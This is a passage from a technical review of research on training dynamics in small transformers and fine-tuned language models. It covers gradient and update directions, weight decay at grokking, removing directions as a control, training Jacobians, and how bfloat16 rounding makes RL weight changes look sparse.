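The slopes of the score are therefore a weighted sum of the slopes of the centroid's entries. In a transformer, attention and normalisation keep this relation from being exact, so the advantage holds only to some degree. *GrokAlign* (2025), an earlier paper on centroids and grokking, also connects centroids with the neural tangent kernel, a standard tool in learning theory. The kernel consists of inner products between the scores' slopes with respect to the weights.

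Xu's simplified centroid may add to the advantage. For one example, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

$$\sum_c \left(p_c - \mathbf{1}[c = y]\right)\nabla_\theta f_c(x),$$

where $p_c$ is the probability that the network gives to answer $c$, and the bracket is 1 for the right answer $y$ and 0 for the others. Suppose there are three answers with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is right. The coefficients are then −0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to zero. The original centroid gives all three scores a weight of 1, so the inner product of its weights with these coefficients is zero. Xu's version uses only the right answer's score, which has the largest coefficient. The slopes of different scores can overlap, so this doesn't mean that the original centroid would give a low ratio, but it would be a harder test.

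Using random directions as the baseline also makes high ratios easier to reach. *Implicit Regularization via Neural Feature Alignment* (2020) moved the weights of a trained image classifier in many directions and found that most barely changed its outputs. The exceptions were the top singular vectors of the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. Gradients are combinations of those derivatives, so they should score higher than random directions on almost any measure that depends on the outputs.

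The shared derivatives may not explain everything. In the two-weight network, the gradient and the centroid's slopes are parallel before any training, whereas Xu's ratios for the four tasks rose during training. Something about the network must have changed, though its sensitivity may simply have become concentrated in fewer directions, which would raise the ratio for any gradient.

Better baselines could separate these possibilities. One is the gradient for randomly shuffled answers, which uses the same derivatives but doesn't point towards the right solution. If its ratio were as high as the real gradient's, a high ratio would be weak evidence of learning. In the shared network, a researcher could also move the weights along the gradient for addition and measure the centroids for multiplication. A ratio that was high only when the two tasks matched would be much stronger evidence of task-specific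 feature directions than a comparison with random directions.

### One gradient, twenty gradients or one per example

Using a single gradient instead of a window of 20 gave a ratio of 648, about twice the highest peak in the single-task table. Xu concedes that the derivatives shared by the gradient and the centroid partly guarantee this value. This result also means that the window doesn't cause the high ratios in single-task networks. Xu says it reduces noise there.

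If noise were the main limitation, however, adding 19 more gradients should have raised the ratio. It more likely fell because older gradients are out of date. The weights change over the 500 or so steps that a window covers, and the window's leading direction is a compromise between gradients from different points in training. The direction that affects the centroids most at the current checkpoint should be closest to the current gradient.

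A window can also supply three directions, while a single gradient supplies only one. Xu argues that windows are necessary when there are several tasks, because one gradient per task at each checkpoint is too noisy to give a reliable direction. The paper takes its window length and number of directions from earlier work on updates and doesn't vary either systematically.

The results could also depend on the batch, since Xu drew only one. In the study of addition and multiplication, Xu found that gradients from different batches of the same task had cosine similarities of 0.77–0.84 with a weight decay of 1, but only 0.14–0.49 with a weight decay of 0.1. The choice of batch may therefore make little difference at a weight decay of 1, which was used for the coupling ratios, but a large difference at other settings.

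Another way to get several directions is to compute a separate gradient for each example at a single checkpoint and apply singular value decomposition to these gradients. This avoids mixing different stages of training. It also preserves conflicts between examples' gradients, which averaging over the batch can hide, just as summing over tasks can hide conflicts between tasks.

Researchers had already used this idea to look for the parts of a network that handle different kinds of input. *Uncovering Model Processing Strategies with Non-Negative Per-Example Fisher Factorization* (2023) broke down matrices computed from each example's gradients into a small set of shared components. Many corresponded to recognisable behaviours, and changing the weights along selected components disrupted the corresponding behaviour. A version that used the gradients directly needed less computation and worked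 about as well when there were few possible answers. With many answers, it concentrated on the dominant components and missed others, which could be a problem for arithmetic modulo 97.

*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (2025) instead takes the gradient of the difference between each example's output and a reference output. It then searches for weight directions that strongly affect some examples and hardly affect the rest. Such a direction is more informative than one that only changes the centroids a lot, because we also learn which examples it affects strongly.

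### Which part of the update lowers the ratio

Momentum, rescaling, weight decay and cancellation between tasks could all plausibly lower the ratio for updates, but Xu's paper doesn't isolate any of them.

The updates also cover more training steps than the gradients do. A window of 20 updates includes every step in a period of 500 steps for the single-task networks or 4,000 for the shared network, while a window of gradients samples the same period at only 20 points. Adding up many steps can change the leading direction even under plain gradient descent, as it did in the toy valley.

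The update ratios fell from 3–9 to at most 1 when Xu went from one task to four, but the gap between checkpoints also grew from 25 steps to 200, which makes the two sets of results harder to compare. Saving the shared network every 25 steps, or analysing the single-task networks at 200-step intervals, would show how much of the fall is due to spacing.

*Matched Specialization, Different Adaptation* (2026) tests one ingredient of training in isolation. The experimenters first trained networks with a method that removes the conflicting parts of two tasks' gradients, then copied only Adam's running average of squared gradients from those networks into ordinary ones. Across 40 seeds, this reduced the recipients' loss of specialisation over the next ten updates by 0.047. When the experimenters rescaled the copied averages to match the recipient's original overall step size, copying them instead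 increased the loss of specialisation by 0.011. Without that second test, they might have attributed the reduction to the detailed pattern of rescaling, when it depended on the overall step size.

A similar experiment could explain Xu's gap. Starting from the gradients, a researcher would add one ingredient at a time and measure the coupling ratio after each:

1. the gradient at each checkpoint on the fixed batch, as in Xu's analysis
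2. the sum of the gradients used in training between checkpoints
3. the same sum with momentum
4. the same sum with momentum and rescaling
5. the full update, including weight decay.

A large drop between two neighbouring stages would show which ingredient caused it, at least when the ingredients are added in that order. The second stage requires logging during training.

Weight decay is a strong candidate for what lowers the coupling ratio. *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026) split the updates of networks trained on two other tasks into a part from the gradient and a part from decay. At grokking, decay supplied more than 94% of the movement along the leading update direction on both tasks. The paper didn't measure centroids, so it can't show that decay lowers the ratio, and its tasks and window length differ from Xu's.

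### An experiment in which updates did better

Updates can work better than gradients for finding a useful change in the weights. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko (2026), in *Recoverable but Not Stationary*, compared the two independently of Xu. They trained a network on several tasks, continued on one task until it forgot another, and then briefly trained it on the original mixture so that it recovered. They asked which directions best describe the change in weights during recovery.

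Their clearest results come from six runs with two small language models, DistilGPT-2 and GPT-2. They trained only LoRA adapters, small sets of extra weights added to a frozen model. One basis consisted of the first ten recovery steps, and another of the leading directions among gradients for the forgotten task that were all computed at the checkpoint where recovery began.

| Basis | Share of the recovery's squared displacement | Accuracy gain from random search | Accuracy gain from restricted training |
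|---|---|---|---|
| First ten recovery steps | about 77% | 0.165 | 0.012 |
| Task gradients at the start | about 15% | 0.023 | 0.052 |

Like Xu's ratio, the first column has a built-in bias, but this one favours updates. The total displacement is the sum of the recovery steps, so the first ten steps are bound to capture some of it.

The random search is a better test because it measures accuracy. Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko tried many random weight changes of equal length within each basis and kept the best. The early recovery steps did better by a factor of seven. They had an advantage, though, because a researcher can know them only after starting the recovery, whereas the task gradients are available beforehand.

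The ranking reversed when Piontkovskaia and Nikolenko trained the model while restricting its movement to each basis. Restricting it to the task gradients gave nearly the full 0.060 gain from unrestricted training, while restricting it to the early recovery steps gave little. They draw no conclusions from these results because they expect such restricted training to behave erratically. In their separate experiment with a small transformer trained from scratch, recovery restricted to the task gradients reached an accuracy of only 0.10, compared with 0.30 without the restriction.

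Gradient directions in the same transformer also changed quickly. After 100 steps of recovery, the overlap between a task's leading gradient directions and those at the start had fallen from 1 to 0.12–0.17. If directions change this quickly in Xu's networks, a window of 20 gradients taken 25 steps apart combines directions that have little in common, which would help to explain why a single gradient had a higher ratio.

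Updates can also help show when a network changes. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) tracked the gap between the second and third singular values of windows of updates in 36 modular arithmetic runs. The gap shrank by a factor of 15 to 110 in all 12 runs that grokked, and by a similar factor in only one of the other 24. An absolute gap also shrinks if all the updates get smaller, so the result doesn't show that the directions changed. But it does separate the two groups of runs, and it comes from the same kind of data that gave ratios of 3–9 for single tasks and at most 1 for four tasks.

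## How weight decay changes what an update direction means

The leading update direction can come mainly from the gradient at one stage of training and from weight decay at another. Xu measured this change in small transformers trained on two sequence tasks (*The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge*, early April 2026).

In the first task, a network with about 150,000 parameters takes in 24 opening and closing brackets and predicts how many are open at each position, learning from only 50 sequences. In the second, called SCAN, a network with about 1.5 million parameters translates commands such as "jump left twice" into actions, learning from 2,048 examples. Xu trained each network with weight decay set to 1 and to 0, using three random seeds for each setting. All six runs with weight decay grokked, and none of the runs without it did. With weight decay, the bracket networks grokked after 600–1,400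 steps and the SCAN networks after 2,500–4,000.

### Splitting an update in two

An AdamW step is exactly the sum of a gradient part, which includes momentum and rescaling, and a decay part, $-\eta\lambda\,\theta_t$. To split the update between two checkpoints in the same way, the researcher has to add up each part over all the steps in between, because the weights keep changing.

Xu took windows of five updates to the attention weights, found the leading direction $v_1$, and projected the gradient part and the decay part onto it, giving $a$ and $b$ respectively. If energy means squared projection, as it usually does, the gradient's share of the energy is $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$.

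The earlier two-parameter example shows the calculation. The weights were $(0, 5)$, the gradient part was $(-0.001, -0.001)$ and the decay part was $(0, -0.005)$. If every update in the window points the same way as their sum, then $v_1 = (0.164, 0.986)$, and

$$a = -0.00115, \qquad b = -0.00493, \qquad \frac{a^2}{a^2+b^2} = 5.2\%.$$

Both projections are negative, so the gradient and the decay push the same way along $v_1$.

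### Three readings from the same run

The table gives the gradient's share of the energy along $v_1$.

| Task | Before grokking | At grokking | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | 97.6% | 5.3% | 87% |
| SCAN | 88.7% | 0.2% | 2% |

During a SCAN run, the leading update direction therefore shifts from one in which the gradient is changing the network to one in which weight decay is shrinking it. Xu describes this as a lifecycle with two phases. The bracket networks don't fit that description, because the gradient supplies most of the movement again late in training.

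A quantity measured at grokking may change with further training. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, studied a different quantity, the effective number of dimensions in a network's embedding. In small networks trained on modular arithmetic, this number was three to five times higher at grokking than the value it eventually settled at.

The window length is another reason for caution. An earlier study of the same tasks, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026), saved the bracket networks' weights every 200 steps. If the April runs used the same spacing, five updates cover 1,000 steps, and the fastest network had completed only three updates when it grokked at step 600. In a later paper, *Feature Repulsion and Spectral Lock-in* (Xu, 2026), a grokking detector based on the singular values of updates gave false alarms in all three control runs with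 windows of five or ten updates, but in none with windows of 20 or 30.

Xu also found that the gradient and weight decay push the weights the same way along $v_1$ at grokking, but in opposite ways along the third and fourth directions. The agreement along $v_1$ appeared in every run that grokked and in none of the others. But the others had no weight decay, so they could not have shown it. A better control would use some weight decay, but too little for the network to grok. Verma (2026), in *Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers*, found that small transformers on modular arithmetic rarely grok when the decay is well below 0.016, so such runs should be easy to produce. Verma cites Xu's split but doesn't repeat it.

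### Learning by shrinking

Learning can continue even when the gradient's share of the update is small. In *The Geometry of Grokking*, Musat (2025) trained the model $\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ on a single example, $1 + 1 = 2$. The weights quickly came close to $(0, 2)$, which fits the example but gives $3 + 5 = 10$. Weight decay then slowly moved them to $(1, 1)$, which adds correctly.

The following calculation, which applies Xu's split to this model, is original to this report. Both inputs in the training example are 1, so the gradient always points along $(1, 1)$. The slow movement is along $(1, -1)$, perpendicular to the gradient, so the gradient's share is 0% throughout the period when the model learns to add.

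Musat argues that the same thing happens in networks that have memorised their training data. The gradient keeps the loss near zero, and decay moves the weights towards the smallest ones that still fit the data. In small networks trained on modular addition with a squared-error loss, the updates aligned most closely with this direction during grokking. That agrees with Xu's finding that decay dominates at grokking, although Xu interprets it differently.

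Xu concludes that weight decay drives compression and not generalisation, based on an experiment that continued training a bracket network after it had grokked. Accuracy was 0.973 without decay and 0.982 with it, although removing decay made the bracket depth easier to read from the activations. The experiment shows that the network can keep its solution without decay, but not that it could have found the solution that way, and none of the networks trained without decay did.

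### Three proposed classes

Xu uses the differences between tasks to propose three classes of leading update direction:

- Functional directions, in modular arithmetic, continue to receive a large gradient contribution after grokking. Moving the weights along one affects the network's responses at a particular frequency, such as 25 for addition.
- Mixed directions, in the bracket task, carry some information about the task and turn by 18 degrees from one window to the next.
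- Compression directions, in SCAN, carry almost no information about the task and turn by only 8 degrees.

According to Xu, the class depends on how much spare capacity a network has. A network with many spare parameters has plenty of directions in which decay can shrink the weights without affecting the answers. Xu therefore predicts that compression directions will dominate in large language models.

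The parameter counts don't clearly support this. The SCAN network has about $1{,}500{,}000/2{,}048 \approx 730$ parameters per training example, and the bracket network has $150{,}000/50 = 3{,}000$. Counting brackets also seems simpler than translating commands. By either measure the bracket network has more spare capacity, yet the compression direction appears in the SCAN task. Each class also includes only one task, and the networks differ in architecture as well as size. Training networks of several widths on one task would be a more direct test.

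### Harmless to move along, harmful to remove

Xu next tested how much the trained networks depend on these directions. Removing the top two from the attention weights $\theta$ means subtracting the weights' components along them:

$$\theta' = \theta - \langle\theta, v_1\rangle v_1 - \langle\theta, v_2\rangle v_2.$$

This cut accuracy by an average of 0.58 in the bracket networks and by 0.49 in the grokked SCAN network. Removing two random directions instead changed accuracy by less than 0.0001 in all 20 trials at each stage of training.

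Small moves along $v_1$, however, changed the loss of a grokked bracket network by only 0.00005. The curvature in that direction was 0.078, compared with up to 1.84 in a network that had only memorised. In the grokked SCAN network, the curvature was 0.001.

In Xu's explanation, the network depends on the direction of $v_1$ but not on how far the weights move along it. A large gap between the singular values keeps the direction stable, and the low curvature makes movement along it harmless. Weight decay can then shrink the weights along this direction without disrupting what the network has learned.

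But removing a direction also displaces the weights. If we remove only $v_1$, the weights move along $v_1$ by a distance of $\langle\theta, v_1\rangle$. If we remove two directions, the weights move within the plane they span. Displacements of some sizes must therefore affect the network. The stability of $v_1$ doesn't resolve this either, because it describes how much the measured direction changes between windows, not what the network computes.

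### A simpler explanation based on size

The two experiments may differ mainly in how far they moved the weights. The following estimates are original. Near a point where the slope is close to zero, moving a distance $d$ changes the loss by about half the curvature times $d^2$. Xu's figures for the bracket network therefore fit a move of

$$d = \sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.00005}{0.078}} \approx 0.04.$$

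The bracket network's weights had a length of about 15 in the continued training run with unchanged decay, so this move is less than 0.3% of their length. If a tenth of their squared length lay along $v_1$, removing that component would be a move of $15 \times \sqrt{0.1} \approx 4.7$. With the same curvature, the loss would rise by $\tfrac12 \times 0.078 \times 4.7^2 \approx 0.9$. The curvature may change over that distance, but the loss can stay nearly flat for tiny moves along a direction and still change noticeably over a move more than 100 times as long.

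SCAN's curvature is so low that this estimate predicts little damage unless the removed component is very large. But the loss can be nearly flat close to a good solution and still rise sharply farther away. Suppose a model with weights $(3, 4)$ gives the right answer a score of $s = 3 + 4 = 7$, and its loss is $\log(1+e^{-s})$. Increasing the weights' length by 1% changes the loss from 0.0009 to 0.0008. Removing the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ sets both weights to zero and raises the loss to 0.69, the same as guessing between two answers.

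Weight decay tends to make the leading update direction overlap with the weights, because the decay part of every step is a multiple of the weights. If decay supplied the whole update and the weights kept roughly the same direction, $v_1$ would point along the weights, and removing it would delete nearly all of them. In the two-parameter example, where decay supplies 95% of the energy, removing $v_1$ changes the weights from $(0, 5)$ to $(-0.81, 0.14)$, which deletes 97% of their squared length.

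Two random directions delete almost nothing. In $D$ dimensions, they hold an average share of $2/D$ of the weights' squared length. The bracket network has 131,072 attention weights, so removing the two directions deletes about

$$\sqrt{2/131{,}072} = 0.4\%$$

of their length. For SCAN, with 2,359,296 attention weights, the figure is 0.09%. Even if the bracket network's attention weights had the full length of 15, the random removal would move them by only 0.06. That is about as far as the small moves along $v_1$, which were harmless too.

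*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir, 2025) gives this explanation some theoretical support. It proves that under gradient descent with very small steps and very weak decay, the network first fits the data, then drifts in the direction $-P\theta$, where $P$ projects the weights onto the directions with zero curvature. Of these flat directions, $P\theta$ overlaps most with the weights. A direction found from this drift would therefore be flat for small moves, and removing it would delete as much of the weights as removing any flat direction could. The theorem doesn't cover AdamW, and it excludes classifiers that can separate their training data perfectly.

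Late in training, the bracket networks are harder to explain this way because the gradient supplies 87% of the energy along $v_1$. However, $v_1$ could still overlap heavily with the current weights if it describes the gradient parts of recent updates. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a decay of 1, only $0.999^{1000} \approx 37\%$ of the weights from 1,000 steps ago remains, and the rest of the current weights comes from gradient parts added since. But the gradient may be turning the weights without changing their length, in which case $v_1$ could be nearly perpendicular to them.

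Deleting a large part of the weights isn't always harmful. In Musat's addition model, removing the direction $(1, -1)$ from the weights $(0, 2)$ deletes half their squared length and leaves $(1, 1)$, the correct solution.

### A control of matched size

Xu writes that the damage "is not a norm effect" because the control removes the same number of random directions. But the control doesn't match the amount of weight deleted. The paper reports neither a control that does nor the cosine between $v_1$ and the weights.

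A suitable control is easy to construct for one direction. Let $c$ be the cosine between $v_1$ and the weights, $\hat\theta$ the weights scaled to length 1, and $r$ a random direction perpendicular to them. The control direction is

$$w = c\,\hat\theta + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;r.$$

The direction $w$ is random, except that removing it deletes exactly as much of the weights' length as removing $v_1$ does. If both removals did similar damage, the size of the deletion would explain the result. If removing $v_1$ did much more damage, its orientation would matter, as Xu proposes. The same method works for two directions if the control plane has the same total overlap with the weights as the original plane.

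Structure can matter even when size is matched. Verma found that re-initialising attention heads in grokking transformers changed how much the heads later specialised, while clipping the weights to a matched length did not. In *PreSO* (2026), a study of language-model training, leading directions still outperformed random ones when both corrections had the same length.

The easiest first step is to calculate $c$ and the corresponding cosine for $v_2$ from the saved checkpoints. If both were below about 1%, removing the two directions would delete little more than removing two random directions, and the explanation based on size would fail.

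## How many dimensions training uses depends on how they are counted

The dimension of training can be anything from one to nearly the full number of parameters, depending on what researchers count. Removing two directions badly damaged Xu's networks, but this doesn't mean training used only two dimensions.

| What researchers count | Question it answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Random directions needed to train well | How much freedom does training need? | Hundreds to low thousands in image classifiers |
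| Directions in which training alters the starting weights | How much of the starting point survives? | About 1,800 of 4,810 in a small classifier |
| Parameters whose stored value changed | How many weights moved far enough to show after rounding? | 8–64% in language models after reinforcement learning |
| Rank of a weight matrix's change | How many independent directions does the change contain, however weak? | Over 99% of the maximum |
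| Components of that change needed to keep the model's accuracy | How few directions are enough? | Often one |
| Components of the training path needed to keep the accuracy | How straight is the path? | Often one |

### Training in a random subspace

In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed a simple way to measure the dimension of training, in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*. They chose $d$ random directions, the columns of a matrix $P$, and let the weights move only along them:

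$$\theta = \theta_0 + Pz.$$

Training adjusts the $d$ numbers in $z$ and leaves $\theta_0$ and $P$ fixed. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $d$ for which the network performs about as well as with ordinary training. *Understanding Gradient Descent Through the Training Jacobian* (Belrose and Scherlis, 2024) reports that it was in the hundreds or low thousands for handwritten digits and small photographs.

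Musat's addition model illustrates what this number means. Any weights with $w_1 + w_2 = 2$ fit its single training example. If training starts at $(0, 0)$ and can move only along the random direction $(5, 1)$, it can still reach $(5/3, 1/3)$, which fits the example. One dimension is enough because the solutions form a line, and almost any other line in the plane crosses it.

Without the restriction, gradient descent would move in the direction $(1, 1)$ and reach the solution $(1, 1)$, which adds correctly. The solution in the random subspace gives 6.67 for $3 + 5$. The intrinsic dimension therefore measures how easily training can reach a good solution, but doesn't count or identify the directions in which ordinary training moves.

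### How the final weights depend on the starting weights

Belrose and Scherlis measured how a small change to the starting weights would affect the final weights. They differentiated through the whole training run to obtain the training Jacobian,

$$J = \frac{\partial \theta_{\text{final}}}{\partial \theta_{\text{start}}}.$$

Its singular values show how much training stretches or shrinks a small change in each direction. A singular value of 1 means the change keeps its size.

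The toy valley gives a simple example. Add a third parameter, $z$, that doesn't affect the loss, and run full-batch descent for 10,000 steps. Each step multiplies $x$ by 0.9, $y$ by 0.9999 and $z$ by 1, so by this report's calculation,

$$J = \begin{pmatrix}0.9^{10{,}000}&0&0\\0&0.9999^{10{,}000}&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix} \approx \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&0.37&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Two of the three singular values differ from 1, so training uses two dimensions by this measure. The dominant subspace has only one dimension, the $x$-axis.

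In their main experiments, Belrose and Scherlis used a network with 64 inputs, 64 hidden units and 10 outputs, which has 4,810 parameters. They trained it on small images of digits until the loss was close to zero.

| Singular values | Approximate number | What training does to a small change |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 500 | Enlarges it |
| Very close to 1 | 3,000 | Leaves it almost unchanged |
| Below 1 | 750 | Partly cancels it |

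About 560 singular values fall between these groups, so the boundaries aren't sharp. Belrose and Scherlis call the 3,000 directions the bulk, but this section calls them pass-through directions to distinguish them from the bulk subspace of the Hessian, in which Song and colleagues trained networks successfully.

The Jacobian predicted almost exactly how training would affect changes along a typical pass-through direction, for sizes from 0.001 to 1,000. Along the direction that training stretched most, the prediction failed at a size somewhere between 0.1 and 1.

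Moving the trained weights along pass-through directions barely changed the network's answers for unseen digits, but for images of white noise it changed them about as much as moving along other directions did. It also had a clear effect on digits with inverted colours.

For example, if a pixel is blank in every training image, the weights attached to it always have a gradient of zero, so plain gradient descent leaves them at their starting values. These weights don't affect the network's output on a new digit where the pixel is also blank, but they do on an image of noise that fills the pixel.

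Weight decay would greatly change the result of this measure, because it shrinks even weights that the training data never affects. After 1,000 steps at the settings of Xu's modular arithmetic experiments, such a weight would have a singular value of 0.37 instead of 1, so it would count as a dimension that training uses.

The pass-through directions depend mainly on the input data. They were similar in networks with different starting weights and in networks trained with shuffled labels. Training on white noise left very few singular values close to 1.

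Belrose and Scherlis then restricted training to some of the directions, adding more until it worked.

| Order in which they added directions | Number needed for effective training |
|---|---|
| Smallest singular values first | About 300 |
| Largest singular values first | About 1,000 |
| Singular values closest to 1 first | About 4,000 |

Only about 3,000 singular values are very close to 1, so a set of 4,000 directions must include about 1,000 from outside the pass-through group. Training therefore began to work only after the set included many of those outside directions. Training that used only directions outside the pass-through group worked about as well as usual.

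Training alters about 1,800 directions in this network, but 300 are enough to train it. Those 300 may not be special, because Li and colleagues found that a few hundred random directions can be enough for similar tasks. Training the same network in a random subspace of 300 dimensions would be a useful comparison. The numbers might also fall with longer training, since Belrose and Scherlis kept the original settings for the restricted runs.

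### Counting the weights that changed

Researchers often compare a large language model's weights before and after fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce answers that someone has supplied. In reinforcement learning, the model typically writes its own answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that reinforcement learning left 68.5–96.0% of the weights unchanged in public models from several families. Supervised fine-tuning left 6–15% unchanged. Yet in four models trained with reinforcement learning, the changes to the weight matrices had an average rank of 99.2–99.8% of the maximum. The changed weights were spread across almost all the matrices, so they didn't form a small subspace.

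The number of weights counted as unchanged depends on how much two values can differ and still be treated as equal. Mukherjee and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 0.00001, and their appendix also gives results for 0.00000001.

| Model and reinforcement learning method | Unchanged at 0.00001 | Unchanged at 0.00000001 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| Eurus 2 7B, PRIME | 77.0% | 75.3% |
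| Math-Shepherd Mistral 7B, PPO | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| Eurus 7B, KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |

For two of these models, the larger threshold hid changes in about a quarter of all the weights. The models store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with eight significant binary digits, in which smaller numbers are spaced more closely. Between about 0.001 and 0.002, neighbouring values are 0.0000076 apart. This gap is smaller than the larger threshold, so a weight can move to the next stored value and still count as unchanged.

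*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with a threshold proportional to each weight's size, small enough to detect any change in the stored value. It reports that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. The difference therefore remains, but reinforcement learning changed most of the weights in some models.

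Mukherjee and colleagues also repeated the training of two models while freezing every weight that had appeared unchanged. The restricted models did slightly better than the originals, with average scores of 41.9 against 40.3 and 72.2 against 69.8. Training the frozen weights was therefore unnecessary for these tasks. But Li's experiments suggest that many other restrictions might work too, so freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights would be a useful control.

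They also emphasise that all the weights of the restricted and original models agreed to within 0.0001. This is weaker evidence, because at their learning rate of 0.0000005 a weight would need about 200 full-sized steps in one direction to move that far. Many weights may therefore have stayed within 0.0001 of their starting values in both runs.

### Updates that disappear in rounding

A weight can appear unchanged even if the optimizer updates it at every step. Near 0.02, neighbouring bfloat16 values are about 0.000122 apart. If an update moves a stored weight by less than half that distance, 0.000061, rounding returns it to its old value. Rounding always erases updates smaller than 1/512 of a weight, and for some weights it erases updates as large as 1/256.

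*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) compared gradients and weight changes in the same reinforcement learning runs, using language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters from three families. About 99% of the gradient's entries were nonzero at each step, yet about 99% of the weights had the same bfloat16 value before and after the step. Training therefore appears to affect almost all parameters or almost none, depending on whether one measures gradients or changes in the rounded weights.

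Their software keeps a more precise 32-bit copy of the weights, adds each update to that copy, and rounds it to bfloat16 when running the model. Small updates can therefore accumulate until they change the rounded value. An original estimate shows how long this takes for a weight of 0.02 if each step is as large as the learning rate:

| Learning rate | All steps in the same direction | Steps in random directions |
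|---|---|---|
| 0.000003, as in Miahi and Belilovsky's runs | About 20 steps | About 400 steps |
| 0.0000005, as in Mukherjee and colleagues' runs | About 120 steps | About 15,000 steps |

Random steps take longer to change a weight because they partly cancel. A count of changed weights is therefore biased towards small weights and weights that kept moving in one direction, and it misses some weights that received updates.

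If training doesn't keep a 32-bit copy of the weights, small updates are permanently lost instead of accumulating. *Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (2026) measured this in robot-control models. A step always left a larger share of the weights unchanged than their sizes alone would predict.

The most direct test of rounding is to repeat the training in a more precise format. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor* and found that training in 32 bits gave the same performance with no sparsity in the weight changes. Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate to make the updates larger, and the sparsity largely disappeared. Both results support rounding as the reason so many weights appear unchanged.

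Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding is only part of the explanation, because training repeatedly favours the same parts of a model. They compared five reinforcement learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and methods. Among the weights in one block that changed in at least one of two runs, an average of 55–60% changed in both. The share would have been 37–47% if each run had changed weights at random.

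But rounding can also make different runs change the same weights, because small weights need smaller updates to change their stored values. Suppose half the weights are small and change in 80% of runs, while the other half are large and change in 20%. If the runs are otherwise independent, an original calculation gives an overlap of

$$\frac{0.5(0.8^2+0.2^2)}{1-0.5(0.2^2+0.8^2)} = \frac{0.34}{0.66} = 0.52.$$

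The random baseline would be only 0.33 because it assumes that every weight has the same 50% chance of changing. But Zhu and colleagues found that the changed weights included more small ones than chance would predict.

They also rotated some weight matrices without changing the model's outputs. In those layers, the overlap with a run on the original model fell to the chance level. They take this as evidence that the model's structure guides the updates. But the rotation also mixes large and small weights, and so changes which positions are easiest to alter after rounding. A better test would compare only weights of similar size, or measure the changes in the 32-bit copies.

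### One change that is sparse, full-rank and nearly one-dimensional

Suppose training changes a small weight matrix by

$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1.1&0&0\\0&0&0.1&0\\0&0&0&0.1\end{pmatrix}.$$

This original example is sparse, because 10 of its 16 entries are zero, and has full rank, because all four singular values (2.05, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.05) are above zero. Yet the first component holds $2.05^2/4.23 = 99.5\%$ of the squared length. Rank counts every nonzero singular value equally, however small, and neither rank nor sparsity shows how much of the change lies in one component.

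In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the first component is enough to preserve what a model learned. For each weight matrix, they took the total change from reinforcement learning, kept only its first component, and added that to the original weights. They report that the resulting models reached, on average, 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy. They needed more components to preserve what models learned from supervised fine-tuning.

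They also scaled the first component up to the length of the full change. If it originally held 4% of the squared length, for example, this would make it five times as long. The experiment therefore shows that the component's direction is useful, but not that the component would be enough at its original size.

The 99.17% is also a share of the final accuracy, not of the improvement. One model in a later study scored 73.9% on a maths test before reinforcement learning and 88.5% afterwards, so it already had $73.9/88.5 \approx 84\%$ of its final accuracy before that training. For that model, a relative accuracy of 99.17% would mean keeping about 95% of the improvement.

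Rounding could help produce a change with all these properties. Suppose the full-precision change has a single component, with entries of equal size, and rounding leaves a random quarter of the entries visible. In a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, the visible change would almost certainly have full rank. But according to an original estimate based on random matrices, its first component would hold about 25% of the squared length, and its second less than 0.1%.

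However, rounding can't be the only reason for the high rank. Shenfeld and colleagues found full-rank changes with every training method they tested. Even a little noise can make a matrix full rank, so the result doesn't show that the model learned in thousands of important directions.

### A straight path can have full rank

In *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026) also describe reinforcement learning as rank-1, but they apply the term to the path of the weights over time. They computed the first principal component of each weight matrix's displacements, as Xu did for each transformer block. A path can have a single principal component even if the weight changes have full rank. For example, if the displacement after $t$ steps is $t$ times the $4 \times 4$ identity matrix, the path is a straight line but every displacement has rank 4.

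Three Qwen language models, with 1.5, 4 and 8 billion parameters, were trained on maths problems for 500 steps. Keeping only the first component for each matrix preserved nearly all the improvement in accuracy. In one representative matrix, the first component accounted for 81.4% of the variation in the top five. The first component's coefficient grew almost linearly, with an $R^2$ above 0.98 for most matrices, where 1 means a perfectly straight line.

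A random walk would give similar figures. Using the shares worked out earlier for displacements without centring, the first component would account for

$$\frac{1}{1+\tfrac19+\tfrac1{25}+\tfrac1{49}+\tfrac1{81}} = 84\%$$

of the variation in the top five. Its coefficient would follow $\sin(\pi t/2)$, with time running from 0 to 1. Fitting a straight line to that curve gives

$$R^2 = \frac{(4/\pi^2-1/\pi)^2}{\tfrac1{12}\left(\tfrac12-4/\pi^2\right)} = 0.96.$$

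Both calculations are original and assume steps of equal size. The path's share of variation is therefore no evidence of a learned direction, and its near-linear growth is only slight evidence.

The predictions that Wei and colleagues made from early training are much stronger evidence. They found the first component using only the first 75 or 100 steps, fitted a line to its coefficient, and extended the line to step 500.

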